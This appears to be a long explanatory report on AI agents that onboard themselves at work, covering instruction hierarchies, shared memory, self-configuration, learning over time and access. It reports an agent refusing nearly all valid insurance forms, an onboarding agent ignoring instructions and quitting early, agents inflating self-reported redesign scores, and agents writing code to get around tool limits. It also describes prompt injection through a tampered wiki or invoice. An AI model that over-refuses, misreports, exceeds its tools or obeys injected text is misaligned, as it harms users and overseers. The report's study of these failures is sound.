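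The £5 is also too low if the supervisor is already answering questions about several other tasks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this situation, in which the agent saves the person's attention for other work by searching, but each failed search makes the next one slightly less likely to succeed. The agent can work on something else while it waits for an answer. OpenAI gives developers similar advice for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. It suggests prompting the model to make reasonable assumptions that it can reverse, state them and keep working. The model should stop when blocked, when the scope changes significantly or when the user has to decide something, and it should check before doing anything irreversible. Paying an invoice is hard to reverse, so the discount would justify a question.

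Nobody appears to have published a test of whether agents ask the right person. In the haulier's case, the agent needs to ask both the clerk and the supervisor, which costs £10 by the figures above. If it asked only the supervisor, the supervisor might sincerely say that no supplier is exempt.

### Whose preferences count?

Sometimes people's preferences conflict with each other or with company policy. A clerk might want a £7,000 invoice paid today, while the supervisor wants large payments held until Friday and company policy requires a second approval.

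OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, sets an order of authority for instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the developers' limits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The 2025 version lists its levels as root, system, developer, user and guideline. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence.

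An employer that builds its own agent would normally give its instructions as the developer, while the clerk and the supervisor would both be users. Under this order, company policy has more authority than the clerk if the employer put it in the developer's instructions, but the supervisor has no more authority than the clerk. If those two disagree, the agent might obey whoever wrote last, unless the employer has said which of them decides about payment dates.

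The 2025 version also gives no authority by default to quoted text or to anything a tool returns, including a policy document the agent finds by searching and presumably its own saved notes when a tool retrieves them. An employer therefore has to state which documents count as policy. This is inconvenient for an agent that is supposed to onboard itself, but it protects against documents that someone has tampered with. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the October update in which a user asks the model to apply new security rules from a company wiki, and the page includes an order to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. The model should stop and ask, since somebody may have hacked the page.

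In another of OpenAI's examples, a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but the model should still stop if the bank details change. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which OpenAI also warns against treating a prediction of what a user will decide as "a decision the user has already made". So an agent may predict from eleven old invoices that the supervisor would exempt the haulier, but it still needs her decision. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

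Researchers have proposed ways to represent several people's wishes at once. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives each user a level of authority, a private context and a measure of how well an outcome suits them. In simplified form, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(a), summed over all users i

where *Uᵢ(a)* is how well the action suits user *i* and *wᵢ* is that user's priority. It may consider only permitted actions, which excludes any that would satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a senior person's conflicting one, or reveal private information to someone without a right to it. Somebody still has to set the weights, and a company that hasn't decided whether the supervisor or the clerk chooses payment dates can't get the answer from a formula.

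Weights are also unsuitable when a decision needs several people's consent. *SARC* (2026) distinguishes "all-of" authority, where every relevant person must agree, from "any-of" authority, where one is enough. A second approval is an all-of requirement, so an agent that assumes any-of will release a £7,000 payment on the clerk's word alone. Sometimes nobody has the final say, for example when the firm's agent and the haulier's agent disagree about an invoice. *MPAC* (2026) argues that settling such disputes requires the parties' agreement, a policy they accepted in advance or an arbiter they both recognise.

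### Personal habits and shared memories

Before applying any of this, an agent has to work out whether something it has observed is a personal habit or company policy. It can check whether the pattern holds when someone else does the job. If the haulier's invoices still go through on one approval while the clerk is on holiday, the practice probably isn't hers alone, although she may have left instructions for her stand-in. A written source would be better evidence, and confirmation from someone who can change the rule would be better still. Until it has one of these, the agent can record the pattern as "what this clerk does", which limits the damage if it is wrong.

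The same question determines where the agent should save a note. Separate memories for each person suit preferences, because people differ and Gao and colleagues found that applying a preference too widely can be worse than using none. They also make it easier for the agent to keep confidences, which can leak through a shared memory.

The case for shared memory is strongest for facts and rules. If the agent files the haulier's exemption under the clerk's name, it may send the haulier's next invoice to the supervisor when somebody else takes over the work. Asking each of ten employees about the exemption would cost £50 instead of £5, and their answers might differ. More people can also spot a mistake in a shared note, though the mistake does more harm until someone notices it.

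It makes sense to keep the director's taste in summaries in a personal memory and the haulier's exemption in a shared one. The supervisor should approve any move of a note from personal to shared memory, because the whole office would then pay its bills according to one clerk's habit.

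## Can an agent choose its own tools, model and prompt?

In self-configuration, an agent changes its own setup or another agent's. It may pick or make tools, rewrite a prompt, switch to a different model or edit a harness. Saving a note about the haulier is not self-configuration, because it changes only what the agent knows. Tools are the simplest case, because an agent can often find and try them without help.

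### Finding tools

The agent in the accounts office could work the accounting package through a browser, clicking as a clerk does. It could also use the package's application programming interface (API), through which other programs read and change its records. Or it could use ready-made tools built on top of the API, such as "create invoice". Developers often offer these through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in 2024. When an agent connects to an MCP server, it receives a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it accepts. Nobody has to write the tools into the prompt, but the agent can do only what the listed tools allow.

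*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) measured how much this restriction matters. It tested three agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms: ServiceNow, GitLab (for managing software projects) and ERPNext (for accounts, stock and purchasing). One agent had MCP tools published by outside developers, one had a browser, and one had a terminal, a text window where it could write code and call the API directly. The table gives each agent's success rate and average cost per task.

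| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

The MCP agents failed mostly because they lacked the right tool. One agent asked to order an iPad Pro found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead. Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, 210 needed something that none of the 83 ServiceNow tools could do. On the 444 tasks that were possible with all three set-ups, Sonnet 4.6 still did worse with MCP tools (51.6% success) than from the terminal (72.7%), because many tools let it fill in only some of a record's fields.

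The terminal mattered less than unrestricted access to the API. When Bechard and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a single tool that could send any API request, the model solved 73.5% of the tasks at $0.15 each.

The agents in this comparison didn't have the platforms' documentation, so they relied on what the models already knew and on trial and error. The terminal agent that ordered the iPad began by trying addresses that didn't exist, then read the error messages and tried others. In a separate test, agents that could keep notes between tasks cut their costs on ServiceNow by 44% and raised their success rate on ERPNext by 5.3 percentage points. One agent noted that an ERPNext setting called "so_required" works the opposite way from what its name suggests, so switching it on lets people issue invoices without a sales order.

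Agents were worse at choosing between tools. With both a browser and a terminal, Sonnet 4.6 solved 72.0% of the tasks, no more than with the terminal alone, at more than three times the cost. On ServiceNow, it made 82% of its calls through the browser, although the researchers had told it to prefer the terminal for work on data. It would make 30 to 50 browser calls to filter a list, which took the terminal agent a few requests. An agent that always picked the better of the two tools would have solved 89.1% of the ServiceNow tasks. Opus 4.6 chose somewhat better and solved 83.0% of those tasks, compared with 79.1% using only the terminal, so newer models may have less trouble with this.

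The tasks were simple, and most needed only a few API calls in one system. The researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells one of the platforms. Their results still suggest that a firm can't control an agent just by leaving tools off its list. On 12 tasks, the MCP agent wrote its own code and ran it on the server to reach data that no tool provided.

### Making tools

An agent that keeps repeating the same steps can turn them into a tool. Suppose the agent finds the haulier's purchase orders by opening a search page, choosing the supplier, setting two dates and sorting by amount. It could combine these steps into one command that takes a supplier and a date range. *WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Salesforce system that does this for websites.

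1. An agent explores the site and lists functions worth having, such as searching or posting a comment.
2. It carries out each function in the browser and records which parts of the page it used.
3. A second agent turns the recording into a script with named inputs. Where possible, it replaces a series of clicks with a web address that already contains the search terms.
4. A fresh browser agent tries the tool on test inputs. If the tool fails, the second agent repairs it, and a tool that keeps failing never goes into use.

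The second agent tries to minimise the sum of the share of tests that fail, the number of steps, and the share of steps that need a language model. A script without a model is faster and does the same thing every time.

WALT completed 52.9% of tasks on VisualWebArena and 50.1% on WebArena, two benchmarks built on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites. People completed 88.7% and 78.2%. The tools account for only part of WALT's performance. On a classified adverts site, they raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 57.5% to 61.5% and cut the average task from 8.9 steps to 6.5. Tools that the researchers demonstrated by hand raised the success rate to 66.0%.

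A later paper, *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit when it ran WALT with five models, using tools made by GPT-5-mini. On WebArena, the tools raised the weaker GPT-5-nano's score from 24.4% to 28.6%, but GPT-5-mini stayed at about 46% and the stronger GPT-5 fell from 52.9% to 50.9%. When GPT-5 made the tools for one of the sites, GPT-5-mini gained 4.4 points there and GPT-5 gained less than one. Tools therefore seem to transfer ability from a stronger model to a weaker one, much as Chalef and colleagues found with skills. An agent that makes its own tools may save some steps, but it probably won't solve many more tasks.

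Human-written API tools raised all five models' WebArena scores by 12 to 20 points, though in a different harness where the models started from lower scores. Lou and colleagues also found that another system's more elaborate agent-made tools often went unused because they were too specific. They recommend building tools for fixed, repeatable operations and leaving judgement to the agent. In the accounts office, a tool that fetches a supplier's orders would be safe enough, but one that approves and pays every invoice under £5,000 would go out of date as easily as the scripted bot.

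### One agent sets up another

*AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026) goes further and lets one agent change another's prompt, model and harness. Its developers wanted to stop agents from submitting faulty requests to insurers. In the United States, a doctor often needs an insurer's approval before ordering genetic sequencing. For *Hard to Halt*, Nie, Chung and colleagues (2026) built a simulated insurer's website and 836 artificial patient records, some of which contained errors that should have stopped the request. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro about the faulty records directly, it identified 91% of the problems. But when the larger models filled in the forms through a browser, they almost always submitted the faulty requests. *AutoOnboarder* puts the share these models caught at under 0.5%. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash withheld 17% of faulty requests, but it completed far fewer tasks.

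AutoOnboarder consists of an "Executor", which fills in the forms, and an "Onboarder", a coding agent that adapts it. The Onboarder was Claude Code running Opus 4.8. It had 20 practice cases, 12 rounds and a target cost per case, and each round went as follows:

1. The Onboarder makes one change to the Executor's prompt, model or harness.
2. The Executor works through all 20 practice cases.
3. A second machine, which holds the correct answers, returns a score and comments on each case.
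4. The Onboarder reads the logs, the score and the cost, and keeps or reverses the change.

At the end, the Onboarder nominated one version for a final test. It could not nominate a version that had cost more than 1.5 times the target in practice.

The final test used 180 held-out cases, which stayed on the second machine so that the Onboarder couldn't see them. Of these, 39 were valid and 141 contained an error, such as a sample collection date before the patient's birth. There were 23 kinds of error, more than the number of practice cases, so the Onboarder couldn't prepare the Executor for each one separately.

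Score = 0.5 × share of valid cases handled correctly + 0.5 × share of faulty cases handled correctly

A valid case counted only if the Executor submitted the form with all 37 fields right. A faulty case counted only if the Executor stopped and gave the correct reason. In the best run, the Executor submitted 10 of the 39 valid forms perfectly and stopped correctly on 74.5% of the faulty ones:

0.5 × 10/39 + 0.5 × 0.745 = 0.128 + 0.373 = 0.501

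The starting point, Gemini 3.5 Flash with an unmodified harness, scored 0.319 and cost $0.934 per case. The Executor in the best run cost $0.032 per case, 29 times less.

The two agents also failed in different ways. The original refused to submit 38 of the 39 valid forms, so nearly all its points came from stopping. The best run's Executor submitted 37 of them, but 27 of those had at least one wrong field. Neither could work unsupervised in the accounts office, because the original would send almost every invoice back and the Executor would process almost all of them but get some detail wrong on most.

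### Three identical runs, three different agents

Arora and Liu ran the whole procedure three times with the same practice cases and the same target of $0.04 per case. The resulting agents scored 0.323, 0.501 and 0.199. The third agent did worse than the agent it was meant to improve on and submitted only two of the 39 valid forms.

Very little of this spread came from the final test. The first run's agent scored 0.323, 0.340 and 0.326 when tested three times. The standard deviation was 0.009 across these retests and 0.152 across the three onboarding runs. A company that ran the procedure once would get a reliable measurement of one agent, but it wouldn't know whether a second run would produce a much better one.

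Failed model swaps were one cause. Across six runs, the Onboarder changed the Executor's model in 24 rounds, and 15 of those ended in a crash or a discarded change. Some cheap models couldn't produce output in the format the harness required, some couldn't read images, and some hit their providers' rate limits. Each failure used up one of a run's 12 rounds, and two of the three repeated runs lost early rounds this way.

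The Onboarder also ignored instructions. It often chose models whose names it recognised instead of consulting the benchmark data it had, and sometimes declared the job finished or impossible before using all its rounds. In some runs it stopped trying to get the Executor to submit forms. It changed the harness in at most two rounds of any run, even after the researchers told it to use all three options. They couldn't tell why from its reasoning, but 12 rounds may have been too few for such a large change.

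The Executor also lacked information it needed. A perfect form requires exact diagnosis codes from a long standard list, which the Onboarder couldn't supply because it had no internet access. Arora and Liu recommend giving future systems a tested selection of models, a more structured way of working and restricted access to reference material.

In another run, the Onboarder could change only the prompt of an agent that started on a cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent's score rose from 0.028 to 0.409, at $0.016 per case. When the Onboarder could also change the model, the agent scored 0.325. The difference is well within the spread between identical runs, so it doesn't show that a company should change only prompts.

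This is a small study of one simulated task, with at most three repeats. It is good evidence that the same procedure can produce very different agents, because the retests rule out the final test as the main cause of the differences. It is much weaker evidence that onboarding restores the judgement that models lose in a browser. The agents in the earlier study submitted nearly everything, but Arora and Liu's starting agent refused nearly everything, so it didn't have the fault they set out to fix. They suspect that providers had quietly changed their models. A simpler explanation may be that Arora and Liu used a different model from those in the earlier study, on a harder set of cases.

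A company could reasonably run such a procedure several times and keep the best agent. At the prices in this study, testing each candidate on 180 cases would cost about $6 to $12. The company would then need new cases to measure the chosen agent's performance, because the highest of several scores is partly due to luck.

### Redesigning the harness

AutoOnboarder rarely changed the harness, but other systems focus on changing it. They build on prompt optimisers, which search for better wording, and on ADAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In ADAS, a model programs new agents and archives the best designs. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code.

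In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent reads the code, scores and full traces of every earlier attempt before writing the next harness. On three text-classification tasks, the resulting harness averaged 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for the best one designed by hand. During the search, the typical harness reached 50.0% when the coding agent could read the full traces, but only about 35% when it saw scores alone or scores with summaries.

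Research continued through the autumn of 2026. *HarnessFlow* (2026) chooses which earlier version of the harness to build on when a developer can run only a few tests. *Turbo Harness* (2026) takes a harness that already works well in general and adapts it to each task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) alternates between improving the harness and training the model.

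The results depend heavily on which model does the redesigning. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, gave five models the same simple harnesses to improve, with a fixed testing budget and a hidden final test. They measured how much of the possible improvement each model achieved:

Gain = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

On questions about office documents, the original harness scored 0.341. Claude Opus 5 raised the score to as much as 0.76 or so, a normalized gain of 0.63. GPT-5.6 Terra gained at most 0.14 on this task and made no measurable difference on research or command-line tasks. Later models would probably do better, since the gain on the office task rose from 0.03 to 0.49 over five successive GPT releases. In most runs, the final score was lower than the best score recorded while the model was working, so a company shouldn't rely on the figure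 an agent reports for its own redesign.

A redesigned harness may also do no better than trying again. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on command-line tasks with equal budgets. Without outside feedback, three models averaged 68.2% with the original harness and 67.4% after redesigning it. When they attempted each task five times and picked their own best answer, they averaged 72.3%. In another test, the models redesigned the harness using feedback on some tasks, then averaged 63.2% on new ones, the same as before the redesign.

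Redesign worked much better on unfamiliar video games than on command-line tasks, most of which a basic harness could already handle. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 when it could revise its memory, skills and tools while playing. The games gave constant feedback and had rules the model had to discover. But the model adapted to each game separately, so this doesn't show that one redesign would help with many kinds of work.

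Like the games, an accounts office has private rules to discover, but it provides little feedback. It also can't pay an invoice five times and keep the best attempt, so it has more to gain from a harness that makes the first attempt reliable. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that redesigning the harness often brings this kind of improvement. On a task of predicting criminal charges, a new harness raised accuracy by 25 points, and 21 of those came from cases that the old harness had already got right at least once in 64 attempts.

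The same harness did worse when the researchers moved it to other subjects. One new task was to sort each bank customer's message into exactly one category. When there were many short category names, the harness switched to a prompt that allowed several answers, because a criminal case can involve several charges. A message from a customer who needed a new card and lived in the United States therefore got two categories and was marked wrong. Kim and colleagues found the cause by reading the harness's code. An office that moved its agent from invoices to expense claims would need to make the same kind of check.

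## Do agents get better with time on the job?

An agent may handle 40 invoices a day, but the model behind it starts each task afresh unless the harness, the software that runs the model, has stored something from earlier ones. In most systems that learn from repeated work, the agent attempts a task, gets feedback, reflects on it, stores a lesson and retrieves that lesson for the next attempt. Suppose a stationer sends the accounts office a credit note for £400, which reduces what the office owes.

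1. The agent mistakes the credit note for an invoice and prepares to pay £400.
2. The clerk rejects the payment.
3. A model, often the same one that runs the agent, reads the trace and works out what went wrong.
4. It saves a lesson: "A credit note lowers the balance. Enter it as a negative amount."
5. Some weeks later another supplier sends a credit note. The harness finds the lesson and adds it to the prompt.
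6. The agent enters the credit note correctly.

The cycle can fail at any step. For example, the clerk might fix the entry herself without telling the agent, or the search might miss the lesson because the next supplier calls its document a refund.

The kind of feedback matters too. In one part of *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), seven models tried a calculation, received feedback, and tried the same calculation on new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems when the feedback included an explanation and working code, but only 6% when it contained just the right answer. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 78% and 34%. Reusable code probably explains much of the gap, but a clerk who explains why a payment was wrong will probably still teach the agent more than one who just clicks "reject".

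### MUSE: an agent that reviews its own work

*Learning on the Job* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes MUSE, a system that runs the whole cycle without a person. One agent does the work and a second checks it.

1. The working agent splits a task into smaller ones, each with a goal.
2. It sees a list of stored procedures and can open any that look useful. It then has a limited number of actions to reach the goal.
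3. The checking agent, called the Reflect Agent, reviews the result. It compares the working agent's conclusions with the trace and makes sure that any files are complete. It can also open the applications and look for itself.
4. If the work passes, the Reflect Agent saves the steps as a procedure. If it fails, the Reflect Agent writes a diagnosis and the working agent plans again. An agent that runs out of actions gets a second try, in which it may ignore the stored procedures in case they are wrong.
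5. After the whole task, the Reflect Agent saves broader lessons, each of which pairs a difficulty with a way round it, and tips on using particular tools. It then merges duplicates and looks for general patterns.

The broad lessons go into every later prompt, while the tool tips appear just after the agent uses the tool in question.

The researchers tested MUSE on TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with 175 tasks in jobs such as project management and human resources. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked through 18 of the tasks three times and improved each time. According to *Towards Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), the later version of the paper, MUSE scored 64.6 out of 100 on these tasks with its memory and 55.9 without it. Half of the score comes from intermediate checkpoints and half from finishing the task.

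That result partly reflects repetition of the same tasks. On 12 difficult tasks the agent had never seen, its memory raised the score from 23.7 to 33.4, which suggests that some lessons carried over. But the test was small, and the gain was six more checkpoints out of 59. MUSE also set a record of 51.8 on the full benchmark, though memory doesn't explain all of that score. Even without memory, MUSE scored far higher on the 12 difficult tasks than rival systems running stronger models, which scored 2 or 3.

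The Reflect Agent can supply its own feedback because it can check much of the work by looking at the software. In the accounts office, it could confirm that a payment to the haulier exists and is for the right amount, but not that one approval was enough.

### How many lessons to keep

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that IBM has put into its agent products. After each task, a model writes one to three short lessons. In the paper's tests, a separate checker decided whether the task had succeeded, so the model didn't have to judge its own work. The system then merges lessons that give the same advice into "guidelines" and records how many lessons each one replaced. The agent receives either all the guidelines or a selection that combines the most frequent ones with some from similar past tasks.

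DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 290 lessons from 147 practice tasks in AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps that Chalef and colleagues also used. The system merged the lessons into 191 guidelines, which raised the model's success rate on 168 new tasks from 79.8% to 89.3%. The weaker gpt-oss-120b improved from 39.9% to 51.2% with all its guidelines and to 55.4% with about 29 selected ones. The 55.4% may be slightly high, because the researchers used the test tasks to choose the best setup. GPT-5.5 already solved 92.3% of the tasks and gained only 2.9 points, which is about what chance could produce.

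The researchers had first asked for a short list of highly relevant rules. The model wrote twelve that read well but raised DeepSeek's score by only 2.9 points, compared with 9.5 for the full set of 191 guidelines. Of those 191, 144 came from a single lesson each. A summary tends to drop such lessons, like the haulier's exemption, because they seem unimportant. But a guideline that replaces many lessons isn't necessarily correct, and the researchers had to rewrite one of these by hand.

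### The intern's second day

A team that includes several of MUSE's developers later tested it on work that varies from day to day, and it did worse. Their paper, *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026), introduces Trainee-Bench, which treats the agent as an intern at a simulated company. The benchmark has 181 task templates, such as auditing transactions or attending a meeting, and a program fills in the names, files and figures at random. The main test has 50 scenarios of two to six tasks each.

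The instructions leave out information that the agent needs, such as a password, so the agent has to find it in the company's files or get it from a simulated colleague. GLM-5 had the highest success rate of the ten models, at 45%.

To test learning, the researchers ran MUSE for two simulated days. After the first day, the agent received feedback on each checkpoint it had missed and wrote lessons for the second, which had the same types of task in the same order but with different details. The table gives the average share of checkpoints passed, which is higher than the share of tasks completed.

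| Model | Tasks | Day one | Day two, with lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| | Easy | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| | Hard | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| | Easy | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| | Hard | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Fu and colleagues think the lessons often didn't address the mistakes agents made later. An agent that missed one checkpoint on the first day wrote a lesson about it, then failed at a different checkpoint on the second day. Agents rarely failed at easy tasks, so they wrote few lessons from them, and those could be misleading. They wrote more lessons from hard tasks, which helped slightly.

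This better explains why a lesson might be useless than why it would do harm. The researchers also compared the second day with the first, rather than with a second day without lessons. If the new details happened to make the easy tasks harder, scores would have fallen even without the lessons.

Help from people made a much bigger difference. On a selection of hard tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.24 to 0.83 as the researchers gave it more hints, whereas several rounds of learning on its own added only 0.04. The hints contained insights that the agent had failed to find, so it wasn't learning the same things in both cases. Still, the result suggests that a few minutes with a knowledgeable clerk can help an agent more than days of practice alone.

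The two-day test used two older models, GPT-4o from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how well a current model would learn.

### Newer models in unfamiliar games

Recent models can learn a lot from a handful of attempts. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with hidden rules, many of which defy common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. Agents played each game five or ten times and could use what they had learned in earlier attempts.

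All eleven models scored higher on their late attempts than on their early ones, by 9 to 25 points. Claude Opus 5 improved by 21.3 points. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most. Experience seems to be the cause. In a simpler harness, Opus 5's score fell by 5.1 points when the harness erased everything between attempts, but rose by 11.4 points when it kept full records of earlier attempts.

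The researchers also had 21 to 30 college students play each game, and compared the three with the highest peak scores in each game with all the agents. After a worse attempt, these people reached a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The people tried more varied strategies, while agents tended to repeat one that partly worked.

This comparison favours the people, because choosing players by their highest score also selects those who set new bests. The top human records peaked at an average of 84.3, slightly above the 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. But over all attempts, Opus 5 averaged 62.3 and the same human records 53.5. The average matters more than the peak in an accounts office, because every wrong payment counts.

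Office tasks, such as processing invoices, also rarely repeat exactly. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout changed between attempts while the rules stayed the same. With these changes, Opus 5 improved by 3.5 points per attempt, compared with 4.1 when nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per attempt fell from 4.9 points to 2.2. Some agents remembered the position of a good choice on a menu and picked the same position again after the menu had changed.

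The best way to store the experience is less clear. Kimi K3 did better with complete records of its earlier attempts than with any of four methods that condensed them, but the results for Opus 5 were mixed. Condensing can turn weak evidence into a firm rule. After one combination of ingredients failed in a game about making gems, one method gave Opus 5 a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

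Some memory methods make a recent model worse. In *XferAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna without memory answered 48.2% of questions correctly on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The paper's own method raised this to 52.2%, but every competing memory method lowered it. More experience can also make a memory less useful. In *COUNTERMEM* (2026), a method called ReasoningBank did better on new tasks at first, then worse as it processed more of them, while the paper's own method kept improving.

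### Weeks of office work

Few tests come close to a long stretch of office work. The closest is probably *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), for which more than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments each. Later assignments build on earlier ones, and the agent keeps its memory from one series to the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, worked for about 59 hours, or roughly seven working days. It completed 47.7% of the assignments with one chance to revise each after feedback. It passed the first assignment in 86% of the series and all five in 23%.

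A series ended as soon as the agent failed an assignment, and later assignments had more requirements, so the fall from 86% to 23% doesn't mean that the agent got worse with practice. The scores also don't show how much the agent's memory helped. According to the paper, measuring that would take a second run with the memory reset to its starting state before each series.

*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares doing tasks in sequence with doing them independently. On office tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.38 in sequence and 0.26 independently, but it is an old model.

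Cheng and colleagues simulated a full year of running a vending business. In a version with refunds, phishing and machine faults, Claude Opus 4.6 finished all five runs with an average profit of $2,834. However, the model saw summaries of at most eight recent steps at a time, so the test measured steady management more than accumulated learning. The final result can also mislead. In a run without such incidents, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ended the year $495 ahead, but its running total averaged a loss of $10 over the year because it recovered late.

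There is even less evidence from real workplaces. Jayaram and colleagues report benchmark scores and one qualitative example for IBM's products, but not how customers' agents changed over time. Nobody appears to have published measurements of an agent's accuracy in a real office over several weeks or months.

### Lessons, a better model or better requests?

Even with such data, a rising score would be hard to interpret. Suppose the agent in the accounts office handled 80% of invoices correctly in January and 92% in July. By July it had six months of notes, but its provider had also released a better model, and the clerks had learned to attach the purchase order and mention the cost code. Any of these could explain the improvement.

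Researchers can measure how much an agent's notes help by running the same agent with and without them. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this across six kinds of work, including answering questions about an unfamiliar database and predicting sales. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement, a measure Ursekar and colleagues also used for redesigned harnesses. Most of the specialised memory systems gained less. But each series had only tens of tasks, and an office that handles 40 invoices a day would have about 5,000 after six months, too many to put in a prompt.

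*Is this machine playing?* (2026) compares 13 Claude Code agents that had spent 30 hours on a virtual island with 13 identical agents whose memory files were blank. In one task, the experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on a spire, and the new ones placed 3.5. Only the memory files differed, so they must account for the gap.

The accounts office could extend this design to all three causes. It would set aside 200 invoices that the agent has never seen, with the correct treatment of each, and run them on a copy of the accounting package so that no money moves. Two clerks with similar accounting experience would write the request for each invoice, one of them new to the agent and the other with six months' practice. The results might look like this:

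| Model | Agent's notes | Clerk | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| January's | None | New to the agent | 80% |
| July's | None | New to the agent | 86% |
| January's | Six months | New to the agent | 84% |
| January's | None | Experienced | 85% |
| July's | None | Experienced | 90% |
| July's | Six months | Experienced | 92% |

In this invented case, the new model adds 6 points by itself, the notes 4 and the experienced clerk 5. Together they add 12 points rather than 15, because they fix some of the same mistakes. The notes add 4 points with the old model and a new clerk, but only 2 in July, with the new model and the experienced clerk.

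Those 2 points amount to four invoices, which could easily be chance. When Jayaram and colleagues repeated identical runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, about 32 of the 168 tasks switched between success and failure, although the total number of successes hardly changed. They now treat a difference of fewer than about five tasks as noise. The office would need to repeat each run several times or use more invoices.

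A fair test would also have to keep the harness the same. Jayaram and colleagues compared their system with a rival called ACE, but the two used different prompts. Their system scored 89.3% and ACE scored 80.4%. Without memories, the scores were 79.8% and 72.0%, so the memories added similar amounts, 9.5 and 8.4 points.

Saved requests leave out part of what the clerks have learned, such as how to answer the agent's questions. To include it, the office could run a four-week live trial, randomly assigning each invoice to the agent with its notes or to a copy without them. Each version would handle about 400 invoices, with the same model and the same clerks. Someone who doesn't know which version handled an invoice should then check the result. The number of corrections by clerks would be a poor measure, because it also falls when they stop checking.

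## What should an agent be allowed to see while it learns?

An agent can learn only from the records it can open and the conversations it can join. Security teams usually grant access by least privilege, the principle that an account gets only the access its task needs. The firm therefore has to know what the task needs, but it deploys a self-onboarding agent partly to find that out. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

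Suppose the accounts office lets its agent open only the invoice mailbox and the ledger. The agent can find the haulier's eleven invoices with a single approval, but it can't read the approval policy, the accounting package's business rules, or the chat in which the clerk once explained the custom. It will have to guess, or ask staff about things they have already written down. Guessing works badly, since agents scored low on CascadeBench when they couldn't see the rules.

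Suppose instead that the office gives the agent access to the whole finance drive. The agent finds the policy within minutes, but it also finds the payroll, a disciplinary letter and the finance director's plan to replace the haulier in March. It might mention that plan to the clerk, who talks to the haulier every week. Anyone who hijacks the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in an invoice, gets the same access. Reading files about staff also raises legal questions.

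### Whose account does the agent use?

Microsoft's *From Agents to Digital Coworkers with Foundry autonomous agents*, a November 2026 post, sorts agents by who is acting. An assistive agent has delegated access, meaning it works for a signed-in person with that person's permissions. A background service agent has its own permissions but no user account. A Foundry autonomous agent, named after the Microsoft platform that runs it, has an identity and a user account, so colleagues can email it or mention it in a chat.

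| | Delegated access | Background service | Full agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can learn from | Whatever the person who gave it the task can open | The systems its permissions cover, but usually not people's conversations | Whatever its manager grants and colleagues share, including emails and chats |
| Who appears in the log | The person, or both the person and the agent if the software records both | The service, often without the person who wanted the work done | The agent |
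| When nobody is signed in | It generally can't work | It keeps working | It keeps working |

With delegated access, the agent learns only from what the person it is currently working for can see. When it works for the clerk, it can read her messages to the haulier but not the supervisor's notes on approvals. If an invoice arrives at seven in the morning, the agent cannot act on it until somebody signs in.

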